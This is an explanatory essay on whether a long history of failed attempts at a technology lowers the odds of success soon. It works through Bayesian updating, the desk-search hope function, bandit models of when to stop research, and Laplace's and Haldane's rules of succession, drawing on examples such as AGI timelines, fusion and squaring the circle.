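# Does a long history of failed attempts at a technology lower the odds of success soon?

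## The argument from past failure and the terms needed to test it

People reach some goals in science and technology only after generations of failure, and never reach others. Albert Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected one in 2015. Researchers have worked on controlled nuclear fusion for well over sixty years, and no power station runs on it. Geometers tried from antiquity onwards to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only ruler and compass, until nineteenth-century mathematicians proved it impossible. Forecasters disagree about how to use a record of failure when estimating the chance of success within the next few years. Some treat it as the best evidence available. Others think it has little bearing on the near future, or even that success must be overdue. The question takes the same form for a vaccine, a theorem or a thinking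 machine.

### The argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a forceful version of this argument about artificial intelligence in April 2018. He noted that the field's founders wanted human-level intelligence from the start, and that thousands of researchers had pursued it for the 62 years since the Dartmouth College workshop that gave the field its name. He estimated their work at a million person-years, whereas Alan Turing had thought in 1950 that 3,000 programmer-years would be enough. Brooks thought the researchers were hardworking and smart but had taken on "a very hard goal". In July he extended the argument in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, adding the examples of gravitational waves, fusion, the long history of chemistry and an open problem in theoretical computer science. He concluded that some things just take a long time, and he suspected that human-level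 AI would take hundreds of years.

Without the examples, the argument runs:

1. Many able people have tried seriously, for a long time, to reach the goal.
2. None of them has reached it.
3. If success were near, some of them would probably have succeeded by now.
4. So success soon is unlikely.

Premises 1 and 2 are matters of record. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which relies on the assumption that past and future attempts face roughly the same conditions. But a goal can be near today even if it was far off when most of the attempts took place.

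Mathematicians routinely use the same reasoning. In *Reasons to believe* (2006), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it "The Obvious Argument": if decades of research fail to find an object, and nobody had a particular reason to think it existed, the sensible conjecture is that it doesn't. He conceded that everyone can list counterexamples, but thought the cases that fit the argument were far more numerous and just less famous. This is a claim about survivorship bias, the error of judging from cases that people remember because they succeeded, and it is plausible, but Aaronson offered no count.

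### What a failure counts against

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. The odds between two hypotheses after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

Suppose a goal is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each decade of serious work has a 50 per cent chance of reaching an easy goal and a 2 per cent chance of reaching a hard one, so the chance of success in the first decade is the average of the two, 26 per cent. Three decades then pass without success. An easy goal had a 12.5 per cent chance of remaining unreached for that long (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and a hard one had a chance of about 94 per cent. The probability that the goal is easy therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent, and the chance of success in the fourth decade is about 8 per cent.

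Now suppose that hardly anyone worked on the goal in two of those three decades. An easy goal would then have had an even chance of remaining unachieved. The probability that the goal is easy is about 34 per cent in this case, and another decade of serious work has about an 18 per cent chance of success. Both cases involve thirty years of failure, but failure is evidence against a goal being easy only to the extent that an easy goal would have been achieved by now.

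The P versus NP problem, from Aaronson's own field, is a real example. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists think it can't, partly because half a century of work has produced no fast method for the hardest problems of this kind, the NP-complete ones. Researchers have also failed for about as long to prove that no fast method exists, but Aaronson gives a Bayesian argument that this second failure is much weaker evidence for the other side. If a fast method existed, it would be hard to explain why nobody had found it. If none exists, researchers can explain in some detail why the proof is still missing, because they know of specific obstacles that any proof must overcome.

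### Attempts, success and "soon"

A failed attempt is a serious effort that has not reached its stated goal, whether it has ended or is still under way. The squaring of the circle shows why seriousness matters. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, recounts how the Paris Academy of Sciences resolved in 1775 to examine no more papers on the problem, having received over three hundred since 1686. In the paper that provoked the decision, a valet of the Duke of Orléans took the square root of a quantity to be one eighth of it. Three hundred efforts of that quality would be nearly worthless as evidence, since they would have failed whether or not the construction was possible. But the Academy had already made up its mind long before, writing in its memoirs for 1701 that geometers would long since have declared the problem impossible if they settled for strong likelihood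 in place of proof. By then the record consisted mostly of work by scholars, and it correctly suggested that the construction was impossible.

Counting attempts is harder than judging them. AI research since 1956 could be counted as one attempt still in progress or as seventy, one for each year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes this choice an input to his model. He calls the unit a trial, which can be a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work, or a given percentage increase in computing power. One reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains the model, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial". The objection has force against any single unit, so a conclusion is better supported if it holds when the unit changes.

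Success means reaching the goal as stated beforehand, but goals change over time. In 2018 Brooks predicted that fifty large American cities would have no driverless taxi service before 2028. By 2026, on the blog that also carries *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he had agreed to count services in which remote staff can step in, though he had not meant to include them in 2018. "Flying car" once meant a vehicle that could also drive on a road, and now mostly means an electric helicopter without wheels. Whether a record of attempts ends in success can depend on which definition the forecaster uses. "Soon" needs a date for the same reason. Davidson, writing in 2021, asks about success by the end of 2036.

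The prior is the set of probabilities held before taking the record of attempts into account. One way to choose it is to take a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to forecast from, and find its base rate, which is how often success occurred within that class over a stated time or amount of effort. Davidson illustrates the method with invented figures. If 25 per cent of hard computer-science problems are solved within 20 years of work, a project in that class starts with a chance of about 1 in 60 per year. If the same project is instead classed with technologies that automate a wide range of tasks, which in his example arrive less than once a century, its starting chance drops below 1 in 100 per year.

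### Three different quantities

Line 4 of the argument is about the chance of success next, which is the probability that someone reaches the goal in the next stated period, given the failures so far. Statisticians call the corresponding rate the hazard rate. People who argue from failure often confuse the chance of success next with the chance of eventual success (the probability that anyone ever reaches the goal) or with the expected wait.

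The chance of eventual success, the chance of success soon and the expected wait can differ widely. If only one compound could possibly work against a disease, and a trial due to report within a year has a 20 per cent chance of a good result, then eventual success and success next year both have a 20 per cent chance. A goal that has a 1 per cent chance of being achieved each year, for as long as it remains open, is certain to be achieved given unlimited time, but its chance next year is a twentieth of the compound's. The expected wait for that goal is 100 years, although there is an even chance of success within 69. The compound has no finite expected wait, because in four cases out of five success never comes, so a forecaster can only state the wait on the condition that it does. The chances of eventual and early success can even move in opposite directions. In the desk-search problem, somebody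 opens drawers one at a time to look for a letter that may not be in the desk. Each empty drawer lowers the chance of ever finding the letter but raises the chance of finding it in the next drawer.

Brooks's two essays of 2018 address eventual success, the length of the wait, and success soon. He allows that humans may lack the intelligence ever to build a machine of their own level, but he prefers the view that the work will take a hundred years or more. He also tells journalists that human-level AI "isn't coming any time soon". A wait of centuries would make success soon unlikely, but showing that success soon is unlikely would not establish a wait of centuries. Doubts about eventual success don't settle how long the wait would be or whether success will come soon. Aaronson's argument concerns only eventual success, since it is about whether a fast method exists at all.

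### Failed predictions are a separate record

A missed forecast is different from a failed attempt, though the two are easily confused. Brooks's comparison of a million person-years with Turing's estimate of 3,000 shows that Turing was too low by a factor of more than 300. The comparison doesn't show whether the full requirement is two million person-years or two hundred million.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) examined the view that AI has a history of hype and that today's forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic. He traced many of the old predictions to their sources. Some of the founders were over-optimistic, but this seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, and later writers often exaggerate it. Herbert Simon's much-quoted 1960 statement that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years comes from a passage in which he expects people to keep their advantage in many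 jobs. Marvin Minsky denied making the forecast of "three to eight years" that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected adult human-level systems within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. After about 1973, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The experts' best-known optimistic forecasts therefore come mostly from the first seventeen of the seventy years of attempts.

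Failed predictions are evidence mainly about the people who made them, so they matter to a forecast that relies on those people's judgement. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* uses them this way when discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. It points out that some well-known people who now expect AGI within a few years have made similar predictions before and been wrong. That is a fair reason to discount their predictions, but a much weaker reason to think AGI is distant. Forecasts of failure also have a poor record. Brooks recalls in his 2026 essay on time scales that neural networks took sixty years to develop and that people declared them dead many times along the way.

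### The belief that success is "due"

The opposite mistake is to think that a long run of failures by itself makes the next attempt more likely to succeed. The chance of rolling at least one six in thirteen rolls of a die is 91 per cent. After twelve rolls without a six, the chance on the thirteenth is still 1 in 6, because the 91 per cent applied to all thirteen rolls before the first was made. When attempts are independent and the chance of success is known, past failures do not change it. When the chance is constant but unknown, past failures lower the estimate, and Laplace's rule of succession is the standard formula for how much.

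Failures can raise the next attempt's chance of success when they narrow the remaining options, or when each leaves behind a tool or knowledge that the next attempt can use. Anyone who claims this has to identify the option ruled out or the tool or knowledge gained. Neural networks recovered because of specific technical advances, not because sixty years had gone by. In his April 2018 essay, Brooks credits much more computing power, a change to the function inside each artificial neuron, and a way of training the network in stages.

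### What decides the matter

Whether premise 3 holds for a particular goal depends partly on what people had reason to expect at the start. If a goal looked like centuries of work, decades of failure are unsurprising and barely change the estimate. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, a hundred years of failure cut a starting chance of 1 in 100 per year to 1 in 200, but cut a starting chance of 1 in 1,000 only to 1 in 1,100. He concludes that the failure to build AGI up to 2020 was not strong evidence against success by 2036. In his framework, anyone who put that chance below about 5 per cent would mainly be relying on a belief that AGI had always been likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. Brooks holds such a belief. His comparisons with chemistry and gravitational waves are an argument about this prior expectation, and he disagrees with Davidson more about that than about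 the sixty years of failure they both cite.

How much a history of failure lowers the odds also depends on when the work was done. If a field's workforce has doubled every decade, about half of all the work on its goal took place in the last ten years, so the early decades of failure are only weak evidence against success soon.

It also matters whether the means to succeed existed at the time. Nobody could have built an aeroplane, however good their ideas, before there was an engine light enough to lift itself. Gravitational waves are a mixed case. By Brooks's account, Rainer Weiss sketched the successful method only in 1967, fifty-one years after Einstein's prediction, when lasers and computers were already in wide use. Failures before then are weak evidence about how hard detection was with the right tools, though even with those tools detection took another forty-eight years.

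Lastly, failed attempts may or may not have been getting closer to success. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published the first method for linear programming (finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints) with a proof that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Lipton (2014), in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, calls it arguably the most sudden surprise to the West's popular understanding of science since Sputnik, and asks whether something like it could happen again. But there had been a sign that the problem was tractable. Aaronson notes that people had methods for linear programming that were fast in practice long before anyone proved it tractable, whereas industry has wanted such methods for NP-complete problems without getting them. Such signs can mislead, because a measure can improve without bringing the goal closer. Archimedes showed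 that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, and his successors narrowed the interval for some two thousand years without coming any nearer to squaring the circle.

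## Chance of ever succeeding and chance of succeeding next

In the desk-search problem, each empty drawer lowers the chance of ever finding the object but raises the chance of finding it in the next drawer, because fewer drawers remain. If the only change is that failures no longer reduce the number of remaining possibilities, both chances fall.

### The desk problem

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function in a Fruitless Search*, asked people to imagine looking for a letter in a desk with eight drawers. An assistant puts 80 per cent of letters in the desk and leaves the rest somewhere else. If the letter is in the desk, it is equally likely to be in any drawer. The searcher opens the drawers one at a time and never overlooks a letter that is there.

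Let n be the number of drawers, i the number already searched in vain, and L0 the initial chance that the letter is in the desk. The first i drawers can be empty for two reasons. The letter may be in one of the other n − i drawers, which has a probability of L0(n − i)/n, or it may not be in the desk at all, which has a probability of 1 − L0. The chance L that the letter is in the desk, given i empty drawers, is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. Multiplying top and bottom by n gives

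L = L0(n − i) / (n − i·L0)

The remaining n − i drawers share this chance equally, so the chance S of finding the letter in the next drawer is

S = L / (n − i) = L0 / (n − i·L0)

L is the chance of eventual success, and S is the chance of success on the next attempt. Each empty drawer reduces the denominator of S, so S rises. It also reduces the numerator of L proportionately more than the denominator, so L falls.

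| Drawers found empty | Letter is in the desk (L) | Letter is in the next drawer (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* offers a shortcut, which is to imagine two extra locked drawers that hold the letters the assistant leaves elsewhere. The letter is then equally likely to be in any of ten drawers. After seven empty ones, three are left and the searcher can open only one of them, so the chance of ever finding the letter and the chance of finding it in the next drawer are both one in three.

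Before the search, the eighth drawer is as likely as the first to be the right one, at 10 per cent. Its chance rises later only because the first seven turn out to be empty. Falk and colleagues make the same point with a scene from a Graham Greene novel, in which six guests take turns to pull crackers from a barrel that may or may not contain a bomb. One guest rushes forward, thinking the odds will never be so good again. If there is an even chance of a bomb, every place in the queue carries the same 1 in 12 risk before anyone pulls. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a goal a 1 per cent chance of being reached in its fiftieth year can raise that figure in the forty-ninth, if the goal has still not been reached, without having changed their mind about anything.

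Initial doubt makes a large difference by the end of a search. In another example, Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. He remains certain that he will eventually find it, and when only one bust is left, he is certain that the pearl is in that one. Someone who starts at 80 per cent with the desk has only a 33 per cent chance of success at the last drawer. People who say that a breakthrough must be close because so much else has failed are reasoning as Holmes does, but their conclusion follows only if they are as certain as he is that there is something to find.

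### What people answer

Falk and colleagues put these questions to 61 people, 36 of them psychology undergraduates and 25 in their last year of school. Each person answered two problems with the same arithmetic, one about the desk and one about a late bus. The bus has a 60 per cent chance of still running and, if it is, may arrive in any of six five-minute slots before midnight. Each person judged the long-run chance in one problem and the chance for the next drawer or slot in the other. They gave numbers for one problem and, for the other, said only whether the chance had gone up or down.

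Thirty-five of the 61 people saw that the chance of ever succeeding falls after repeated failures, and 27 saw that the chance of succeeding on the next attempt rises. Only 12, about a fifth, got both directions right, and nobody gave a correct set of numbers.

Two mistakes accounted for two-thirds of the answers. Some people kept the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80 per cent throughout, which gives the last drawer an 80 per cent chance when it should be 33. Others kept each drawer at 10 per cent, which makes the chance for the last drawer far too low and also reduces the long-run chance of finding the letter to 10 per cent. Several defended these answers by comparing the desk to a lottery or to the sex of the next baby. They had learned in statistics classes that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, and they applied this to drawers, where past results do change the odds.

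Subjects did better when the researchers drew a desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. Of 54 new subjects, 18 answered correctly. In a further group of 109 students, 44 per cent got the long-run chances right and 67 per cent the next-drawer chances. Yet none of these 163 people could then solve the bus problem. They were students answering imaginary questions on paper, so the results may not carry over to specialists thinking about their own field. But specialists have a harder problem, because nobody can list every possible approach in a research field.

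### When failures use nothing up

Suppose the searcher forgets which drawers she has opened and picks one at random each time. Falk and colleagues show that her chance of ever finding the letter and her chance of finding it on the next look both fall as she fails. After seven failed looks, the letter still has a 61 per cent chance of being in the desk, compared with 33 per cent for the orderly searcher, because she has probably opened some drawers twice and others not at all. But her chance of finding it on the next look is less than 8 per cent.

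The same thing happens with a goal that is either unreachable or has a constant chance r of being reached each year. A reachable goal stays unreached for t years with probability exp(−rt), where exp is the exponential function. An unreachable goal is certain to stay unreached. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the goal is reachable after t years of failure is

L = L0·exp(−rt) / [L0·exp(−rt) + 1 − L0]

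and the chance of success next, as a yearly rate, is r times L. Since r does not change, the two fall in step.

Suppose a goal has an 80 per cent chance of being reachable and, if it is, a 2 per cent chance of being reached each year. The chance that a reachable goal would go unreached for 70 years is exp(−1.4), or about 0.25. After 70 years of failure, L, the chance of ever succeeding, has therefore fallen from 80 per cent to about 50 per cent, and the chance of success in the next year has fallen from 1.6 per cent to about 1 per cent.

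The same goal can also be modelled as a desk with a hundred drawers, one opened each year, with the starting chance still at 80 per cent. After 70 empty drawers, L is 55 per cent, close to its value in the previous example, but the chance of success in the next year has risen from 0.8 per cent to 1.8 per cent. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the starting odds and the record, and nearly agree about eventual success, but disagree about whether seventy years of failure have made success next year more or less likely.

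In both models, the chance of success next is the chance that the goal is reachable multiplied by the chance that the next attempt succeeds if it is. Failure always lowers the first chance. In the eight-drawer desk, seven failures raise the second from one in eight to certainty, which more than makes up for the loss. With a constant yearly chance, the second does not change. So failures bring success nearer only if they raise the second chance enough to outweigh the fall in the first.

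The result also depends heavily on r, the yearly chance of success if the goal is reachable. If r were 10 per cent, seventy years of failure would cut the chance that the goal is reachable from 80 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. If r were 0.2 per cent, the same seventy years would cut it only to 78 per cent. Nobody knows r for a real goal, and Laplace's rule of succession is one way to deal with that.

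### Which research resembles which model

Some research is like searching the drawers of a desk for a letter that may not be there. A team that screens a fixed library of compounds, or sweeps a marked area of seabed for a wreck, can rule out possibilities one by one. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2025) gives the example of malaria. After Alphonse Laveran discovered in 1880 that a parasite causes the disease, researchers had to find out how it passes from one person to another. The candidates included soil, water, birds and mosquitoes. Failing to find the parasite in soil made each of the others more likely, provided that one of them was the answer and the available methods could detect it. It also made it more likely that the methods could not detect the parasite anywhere, just as each empty drawer makes it more likely that the letter is outside the desk. Ronald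 Ross showed in 1897 that mosquitoes were responsible.

The malaria search also shows how hard it can be to rule out a possibility. Researchers could vary the species of mosquito, the time between infection and dissection, and the part of the insect they examined, so finding no parasites in one mosquito ruled out very little.

The odds also depend on whether the list of drawers is complete. Suppose that after four empty drawers the searcher finds eight more at the back of the desk, and still thinks the assistant used the desk 80 per cent of the time. The chance that the letter is in the desk rises from 67 to 75 per cent, but the chance that it is in the next drawer falls from 17 to 6 per cent. Research fields often discover new approaches as the old ones fail. This raises the chance of eventual success but can lower the chance of success soon, unless the new approaches are better than the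 old. A forecaster who treats each doubling of the effort on AI as a drawer assumes, among other things, that the number of drawers is limited.

The constant-chance model fits better when people repeat much the same attempt, or wait for an idea that nobody can plan. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* uses cold fusion as an example. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and interest faded. Those failures counted against the claim and didn't suggest anything better to try. Writing in the mid-2000s, Hussain saw tentative signs that the few remaining researchers might be right, but no generally accepted demonstration has followed. He contrasts this with the 1970s race to make human insulin with recombinant DNA. The people involved thought each of its four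 stages was feasible and doubted only the timing. Delay in such a race gives little reason to doubt eventual success.

If the chance of success is constant, a team with twenty years of work behind it is no closer to success than one that starts today. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, criticises earlier models of research races for this implication and builds one in which a firm's accumulated knowledge affects its chance of success. If knowledge builds up, the chance of succeeding next can rise even when there is no fixed list of options to eliminate. Most large research programmes probably combine options that run out, attempts that repeat, and skills that grow.

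### When to give up

Economists use the same arithmetic to study when to stop paying for further attempts. Their usual model is the two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. One arm pays a known, safe income. The other is risky: if it is good, it pays a large prize at random moments with a constant average frequency, and if it is bad, it never pays. Finding out which it is requires playing it and giving up the safe income meanwhile. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005), several players face the same risky arm and can learn from one another's results. The chance that the arm is good then follows the reachable-or-unreachable formula, with t as the total time all the players have spent on it.

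Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, turned this into a computer game. The safe arm pays 10 units a second. The risky arm has a 50 per cent chance of being good, and a good one pays 2,500 units about once every 100 seconds, or 25 a second on average. A player who cares only about immediate income should quit the risky arm after 41 seconds without a prize, when the chance that it is good has fallen to 40 per cent, because 40 per cent of 25 is 10. A player who looks ahead should carry on longer, because one prize would prove the arm good and make it worth playing for the rest of the game. Given the game's chance of ending at any moment, this player should quit after 119 seconds, when the chance of a good arm has fallen to 23 per cent.

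So a rational player quits while the arm still has almost a one-in-four chance of being good. The decision depends on what the safe arm pays as well as on the odds, and the player should quit sooner if the safe arm pays more. Researchers' decision to abandon a goal is therefore much weaker evidence that the goal is unreachable than it may appear.

Researchers may also stop too early. Keller and colleagues prove that when players base their decisions only on the current odds, they experiment too little as a group, because each would rather learn from the others' experiments. Hoelzemann and Klein tested this on 100 people in Sydney. In pairs whose risky arms were known to be alike, players used the risky arm 59 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in pairs whose arms were unrelated. In groups of three the figures were 54 and 84 per cent. Much of the gap is reasonable, because when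 arms are alike, a partner's failures are evidence against one's own arm. But players whose arms were alike also experimented less at odds where a lone player should have kept going. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *Exploration versus exploitation*, found that people playing alone also typically explore less than is optimal in theory. Games played for small sums are weak evidence about laboratories, but if researchers behave the same way, a goal with a long history of failure may have been explored less thoroughly than its age suggests.

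Models of competing firms add a cost for each year of work and a prize for the winner. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms that keep failing become more pessimistic, cut their spending and may drop out. Hussain finds that a firm's effort equals what it would spend on a goal it knew to be feasible, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to the goal being feasible. That probability falls faster when there are more rivals, because each firm also learns from the others' failures. A rival's progress can have the opposite effect. In Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991), a firm whose rival completes an intermediate stage becomes less likely to win, but it also learns that the project may be easier than it feared, so it may have good reason to continue.

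In all these models, failure makes further work less attractive. Benkert and Letina get the opposite result with a setup like the desk. Their searcher has an endless series of projects to try, at most one of which can work, and each costs more than the last, without limit. They prove that if the search is worth starting, it is never worth stopping before it succeeds, even though success may be impossible and the search may go on forever.

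The proof is by contradiction. If there were a last round, the searcher would pay in it for every project worth its cost, so the most expensive of them would only just break even. If they all failed, every remaining project would become more likely to be the right one. The next most expensive project, which costs hardly any more, would then be worth trying. With an 80 per cent chance that the goal is feasible, a project of a given size is worth two-thirds more after half the range has failed than it was at the start. Because costs keep rising, the searcher does less each year but never stops completely.

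Benkert and Letina conclude that outsiders should be careful about telling researchers to give up, because what looks like stubbornness may be a reasonable response to failure. They object in particular to the suggestion that research projects should have an "alarm clock" to end them on time. Their warning is fair where failures narrow the options. The result about never stopping is more fragile, because it relies on the searcher being able to reduce both effort and its cost to almost nothing. A real laboratory has to pay rent and salaries, and any fixed yearly cost would eventually exceed the gain from such a small search.

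### Why "impossible" needs its own probability

The reachable-or-unreachable model starts with a 20 per cent chance that the goal is unreachable, a figure the forecaster has to put in deliberately. Suppose instead that the forecaster treats every chance of success per trial, from 0 to 100 per cent, as equally likely. Exactly zero is then one of infinitely many possible values, so it has no probability. Eventual success is therefore certain given unlimited trials, however many failures have occurred. Yet after 70 failures, this forecaster would give an even chance that the next 71 trials all fail.

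*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes how statisticians met a version of this problem when they asked how far repeated observations support a general law, such as the conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Under Laplace's rule, the law has zero probability however many cases agree with it. In 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving the law a positive probability before any cases are checked.

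For failed attempts, the "law" is that every attempt fails. This calculation gives that law a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over all possible chances of success. A run of n failures is certain if the goal is impossible and has an average probability of 1/(n + 1) if it isn't. After n failures, the odds that the goal is impossible therefore rise from even to n + 1 to 1, which is a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2)², compared with 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule. After eight failures, there is a 90 per cent chance that the goal is impossible and a 1 per cent chance that the next attempt succeeds, compared with 10 per cent under Laplace's rule.

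Those figures are too pessimistic for most technologies. Spreading the probability evenly implies that a reachable goal has, on average, a 50 per cent chance of being achieved on the first attempt, so even a few failures count heavily against it. Wagenmakers and colleagues give a more general version. If a reachable goal has only about a 2 per cent chance of being achieved in its first year, 70 years of failure favour impossibility by 2.4 to 1, compared with 71 to 1 in the original version. An initial 20 per cent chance of impossibility then grows to about 38 per cent, not 95. Failure can count against eventual success only if the forecaster starts with a lump of probability on impossibility. How fast that lump grows depends on how hard the forecaster expected a reachable goal to be.

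The size of the initial lump of probability has to come from something other than the record of attempts. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, remarked in 1847 that probabilities calculated from repetition alone are only minimums, which other knowledge can raise. For technologies, the most important knowledge is a proof that the goal is impossible or an example in nature of the goal being achieved.

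### Proofs of impossibility and examples in nature

A mathematical proof that a goal is impossible immediately reduces the chance of success to zero, but only for the goal exactly as stated. Ferdinand von Lindemann's 1882 proof that a circle cannot be squared with ruler and compass ended the search for such a method. Archimedes had already squared the circle using a spiral, which those rules exclude.

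Perpetual motion, a machine that does work forever without a source of energy, is the best-known case from physics. Inventors tried for centuries to build one. In 1775 the Paris Academy resolved to reject perpetual-motion machines along with attempts to square the circle, more than half a century before physicists established that energy is conserved. The case against the machines then rested largely on mechanics and the record of failure. In 1847 Hermann von Helmholtz used the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point in his argument for the conservation of energy. Experiments on heat, electricity and chemical reactions independently supported the law, which gave physicists a reason to reject even designs that nobody had tried. Past failures alone could not have justified that. A physical law could still turn out to be wrong, so the probability that perpetual motion is impossible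 is slightly below 100 per cent, but it is so close that one more failed machine makes no difference.

Examples in nature, by contrast, raise the chance that a goal is reachable. Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and bacteria that take nitrogen from the air showed that the process needs no extreme heat. People who expect human-level AI often point to the brain in the same way. Such an example shows that no law of nature forbids the thing. Suppose it raises the starting chance in the earlier calculation from 80 to 98 per cent. Seventy years of failure then reduce that chance only to 92 per cent, and the chance of success next is still about 1.8 per cent a year. If failures continue after that, the more natural conclusion is that r is low and the goal is hard.

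But people may be unable to copy what nature does, or may gain nothing by copying it. The Sun's gravity confines its nuclear fusion, and its core produces only a few hundred watts per cubic metre. A power station with such a low output for its size would be useless, so engineers are trying to run fusion at around ten times the temperature of the Sun's core and to confine it with magnets or lasers. Although the Sun shows conclusively that fusion releases energy, it is very weak evidence that anyone can build a fusion power station.

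## An unknown chance of success each year

Even a forecaster who is sure that a goal is reachable seldom knows its yearly chance of success. Each year of failure makes a high chance less plausible, so the estimate for the next year falls even if the goal and the work on it have not changed.

The estimated chance of success falls more slowly as failures accumulate. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The estimate for the first year is the average of the three, 3.7 per cent. Fifty years of failure almost rule out the 1 in 10 chance and lower the estimate to about 0.5 per cent. Another fifty lower it only to about 0.4 per cent, because failures count most heavily against the 1 in 10 chance, which was already very unlikely.

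### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace faced this problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed a single unknown chance per day and treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at the start. Under the resulting rule of succession, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2).

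A short proof uses random points between 0 and 1. The position of the first point is the unknown chance of success. Each trial adds another random point and succeeds if that point lands to the left of the first. If all n trials have failed, the first point is the leftmost of n + 1 points. The next trial succeeds only if its point is the leftmost of all n + 2, which has a 1 in n + 2 chance of happening whatever the order of the earlier points.

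Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes gives the same answer. Davidson calls the two imaginary results virtual observations.

For a longer period, multiply the chances of failure in each trial. After n failures, the chance that m further trials also fail is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

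Davidson applies this to AGI, counting one failed trial for each of the 64 years between the 1956 Dartmouth workshop and 2020. This gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year. The chance of another 16 years of failure is 65 in 81, which leaves a 20 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

He doesn't accept that figure, because in 1956, with no failures yet on record, the rule would have given a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year and 91 per cent within the first ten. Anyone who knew that ambitious research usually takes a long time would have started with a much lower estimate. Laplace's rule doesn't take that knowledge into account, so only failures can lower its estimate.

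### Years or months

The rule also gives different answers depending on the length of a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine seismologists who have seen no earthquake in a region for ten years and want to know the chance of one in the next ten. One counts the decade as a single failed trial, and another counts it as ten failed trials of a year each.

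| Length of a trial | Chance of a quake in ten years, before any observation | Chance of a quake in the next ten years, after ten quiet ones |
|---|---|---|
| Decade | 50% | 33% |
| Year | 91% | 48% |
| Month | 99% | 50% |

The seismologists saw the same evidence but disagree because they started from different priors. Laplace's rule gives the first trial an even chance of success whatever its length, so a shorter trial means a more optimistic prior. This choice matters most when the record is short. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success within the next 16 years is 19.8 per cent with yearly trials and 20.0 per cent with monthly ones.

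As the trials get shorter, the answers settle on a limit, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit. If T years have passed without success, the chance of success within t more years is

t/(T + t)

After 70 years of failure, this gives a 1.4 per cent chance of success in the next year, 12.5 per cent in the next ten years and 50 per cent in the next 70. The median further wait always equals the time already spent. The expected wait is infinite, because very long waits are too likely for the average to converge.

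Sevilla and Erdil first looked for a prior that does not depend on the unit of time. Only one qualifies, and it weights each possible success rate in proportion to 1 divided by the rate. This prior works when the record contains at least one success, but with none it puts so much weight on rates near zero that the chance of success in any future period comes out as zero. They therefore add one virtual success, which gives a usable answer but, they admit, makes low rates artificially unlikely. They warn that when there is good reason to expect a long wait, the formula is a poor guide until the record is long enough to outweigh that reason.

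Their figures for earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile show how wrong the formula can be. In mid-2022, about seven years after the last one, the formula gave a 52 per cent chance of another by 2030, close to the 56 per cent based on records going back to 1906. But one month after the last earthquake, the same formula would have given a 99 per cent chance of another within seven and a half years. The mid-2022 estimate was close because seven years happened to be near the usual gap between such earthquakes.

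### Gott and Lindy

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula in 1993 without using trials. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed nothing was special about the moment of his visit. He was then equally likely to be at any point in the Wall's lifetime, with an even chance of being in its middle half. If he was in the middle half, the Wall would last between one third and three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Gott called the argument Copernican, after the astronomer who denied that the Earth had a special place. For a run of failures that has lasted T years, the same assumption gives a chance of t/(T + t) that it ends within the next t years.

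The main objection is that the observer usually knows something about how long such things last, or has not arrived at a random moment. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Nobody should expect it to come down after about another month, because most buildings last far longer. With research goals, people tend to ask for a forecast when a field has just begun or a striking result has put it in the news, not at a random point in the wait.

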